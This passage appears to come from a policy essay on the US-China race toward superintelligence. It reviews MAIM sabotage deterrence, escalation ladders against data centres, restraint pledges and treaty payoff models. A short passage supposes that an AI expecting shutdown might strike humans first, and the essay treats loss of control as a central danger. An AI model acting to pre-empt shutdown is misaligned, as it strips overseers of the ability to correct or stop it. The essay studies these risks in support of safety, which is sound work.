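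Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", so that autocracies could not conquer or undermine them. He described the best outcome as an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up, so a Chinese leader could reasonably see the proposal as a plan to end Communist Party rule in China. Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that such arguments give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

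Governments find it hard to reassure their rivals when private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, a commercial company's Go program, as a sign of American state power. The US government has since awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military AI with a ceiling of $200 million, which makes that view easier to defend.

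Fear can also go beyond the evidence. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes the criticism that the commission cited no evidence that Beijing intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Such a project could start the race that the commission wanted America to win.

### Three dangers of racing

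Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose both countries to three dangers. A country might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI it produced.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. China does not clearly appear to be racing now, but an open American bid could prompt it to start, and its factories and electricity would help it compete.

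War becomes more likely when governments disagree about who would win it. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't measure an AI model's abilities from outside, and existing tests of those abilities are often wrong. Two governments might therefore each believe that AI had given them the advantage and refuse to back down in a crisis. One might not know that a secret cyberattack had already disabled weapons it was relying on.

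A government might also attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The US attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals.

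Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect similar caution over AI. Many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing work. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

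An AI arms race carries a risk of losing control of the technology itself, which earlier arms races lacked because nuclear weapons have no goals of their own. A race also tempts governments to skimp on safety, leaves less time for AI safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

Even a race among careful developers could end badly, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5).

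A government that fears another state will rule the world has a reason to build advanced AI, even if that AI might escape its control and rule everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the first atomic test.

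A second security dilemma could then develop between people and the AI. People might want to shut the AI down before it became too powerful to stop, and the AI might expect this. Rendall and colleagues point out that each side might have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

### Winning first and negotiating later

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and use it to bargain. The coalition would hold military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on AI in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in its affairs. He also thinks a country well ahead could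 slow down for extra safety work without losing its lead.

A plan to win the race to superintelligence is most vulnerable before the race is won. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who favour racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both were true, a race would be self-defeating. A rival that knew it was about to lose its independence would have strong reasons to attack the leader's data centres or steal its model. The rival could keep up by stealing if the leader's security were poor, but excellent security would leave it with only force.

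The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The leader could hide the project, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to conceal. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress would give one state a decisive lead, and that AI would be hardest to control when progress is that fast. Even an obedient superintelligence would give a few people overwhelming power inside the winning country, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

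Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against Aschenbrenner because it uses his own assumptions, but it does not show that racing is always irrational. In one of their own examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad as losing control. Holding back is then twice as risky as building, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a government concerned only with its own survival would build.

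That changes if the race could also cause a war. With an independent 15% risk of an equally bad war, building would carry a total risk of about 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and holding back would be slightly safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The argument therefore depends on how likely the rival is to attack, and on whether anything other than racing can stop the rival's project. It also treats concentrated power as a harm, but a leader who expected to hold that power might find it attractive.

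Winning the AI race might bring less than its supporters hope. Mateusz points out that America was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not impose the governments it wanted. If the winner's lead in AI were large but not decisive, both sides could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons. If the lead were decisive, China would have little reason to trust a deal in which America promised not to interfere, because China could not enforce that promise.

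### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence rather than a bid for victory. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang is an executive who, weeks earlier, had urged President Trump in a newspaper advertisement to win the "AI war". They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to giving its owner control of the world, or that risked escaping human control, so no government could expect to finish such a project.

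They describe a series of increasingly severe actions. A government would start by spying, then secretly damage training runs or bribe insiders to tamper with a model. After that, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be among the most severe actions. They argue that protection is impractical because a huge data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

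*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes fully automated AI research as the trigger for sabotaging a rival's AI project. In one example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which is roughly equivalent to a million researchers. The paper recommends that governments agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, keep data centres away from cities and allow inspections. It says the standoff between states is unlikely to last for decades.

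States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before, though these precedents are not very encouraging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's programme and American cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* mainly objects that AI lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival may never identify the step that justifies an attack. Damaged data centres can be rebuilt, and a developer can move its work elsewhere. A saboteur would also risk retaliation. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

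Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. For example, no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what the response would be.

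This answers part of the objection but exposes another problem, which they attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND and to David Abecassis. Sabotage normally does no worse to a country than destroy its project, which the country would also lose by giving up. Suppose a government values success at 100 and expects sabotage to work 70% of the time. Going ahead is worth 30 on average, minus the project's cost, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat will stop the government only if the project costs more than 30 or the saboteur threatens something else the government values.

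Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop such a government. It would force the government to spend money on protection, push it towards less risky methods, and reveal its intentions to others. They doubt that any state would persist against a determined response. But slowing a race would achieve less than the stalemate described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

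The red line is also less clear than they suggest. People and coding agents already share the work of building new AI, so there may be no obvious moment when people stop contributing. Abecassis thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

Training runs often go wrong without any interference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see this as useful cover for a saboteur, but it also makes mistakes likely, because a government could blame a rival for an ordinary fault. The arrangement could become more dangerous with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became well protected against spies and hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

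### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest start from the possibility that the United States will get far ahead whatever its rivals do. They ask how it could convince other governments that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Reassuring them would benefit the United States too, because a frightened rival might attack.

A rival can justify a preventive war only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to get one, and that America would use it to dominate others. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it. They would see a 10% chance of being dominated. If American reassurance halved the third figure, the overall chance would fall to 5%. That might be enough to prevent a war, even though Beijing would still have many doubts.

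Leaders can make a promise more believable by ensuring that breaking it would harm them. If they make it in public, for example, breaking it would lose them support at home and trust abroad. Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. The most reliable promise would be one that America had made itself unable to break, which they call a foreclosure guarantee.

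Two problems weaken any such promise. First, gaining power can make a promise worth breaking. If a government would lose 10 by breaking its promise but gain 1,000 by dominating the world, an aggressive one will promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage and then break its word. Second, intentions can change. American voters choose a president every four years, and Beijing might believe the current one without trusting the next. Patell and Guest accept that restraint would probably not reassure a rival that was sure America would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Their proposal works best while people still doubt that such an advantage is possible.

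### Agreeing on limits

If states agreed not to build superintelligence, they wouldn't need to trust the winner of a race to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such an agreement would be ineffective, because it would ban many abilities that armed forces want, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could still move countries towards a moratorium.

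Katzke and Futerman argue that countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a small table of payoffs, which fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair. Read that way, it gives one country these payoffs:

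| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. An agreement could therefore survive even if inspections were far from perfect.

But this result depends on scoring domination by a rival (0) only slightly below a race between both countries (1). A government that believed domination would end its independence might score it at −50. If the other payoffs stayed the same, it would hold back only if p were above 86%. The government should also lower the score for a mutual race, since it might lose that race. If that score were −40, the threshold would fall to 56%.

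How confident each country must be that its rival is complying with an agreement therefore depends heavily on how well racing protects it from domination. If a country that races is almost as likely to lose everything as one that holds back, weak inspections are enough, but a government that trusts racing to keep it safe will demand near certainty that its rival is complying. If a government valued winning alone at, say, 12 instead of 2, and so above mutual restraint, it would race whatever its rival did.

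Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning secrets that would help in a war. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for a treaty on superintelligence, because developing it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks. Katzke and Futerman do not think a treaty could cover AI in general, because ordinary and military uses are nearly impossible to separate.

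However, it may be hard to keep superintelligence separate from ordinary AI. Companies train commercial models in very large data centres, and the coding agents that help their customers can also help design new AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that enforcement would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore gain time without solving the problem permanently.

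Countries can also share safety methods without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for making AI follow its developers' intentions in the same way, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control. Sharing methods requires much less trust than an agreement to stop, though it would do nothing to prevent state domination.

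### What governments have done

The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" and has promised to remove regulations it considers unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues write that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. In early 2025 it targeted recently hired federal staff for dismissal, including most of the government's AI specialists. It has also repeatedly loosened chip export controls, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, even though a government determined to reach superintelligence first would have good reason to keep those chips from its main rival.

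The United States and China took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Washington said both sides had agreed to the dialogue's name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". That broader name leaves more room for subjects such as chip exports, which Beijing wants to discuss. The governments planned another exchange by November, the month of the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

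Talks and an incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though they do not limit what either country builds. After disclosing the July attack, Hugging Face waited four days to learn whose agents were responsible. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, American officials might have spent those days wondering whether Beijing had begun to sabotage American AI. A quick message from Beijing could have helped, but only if Beijing knew what the company's agents had done and Washington believed the explanation.
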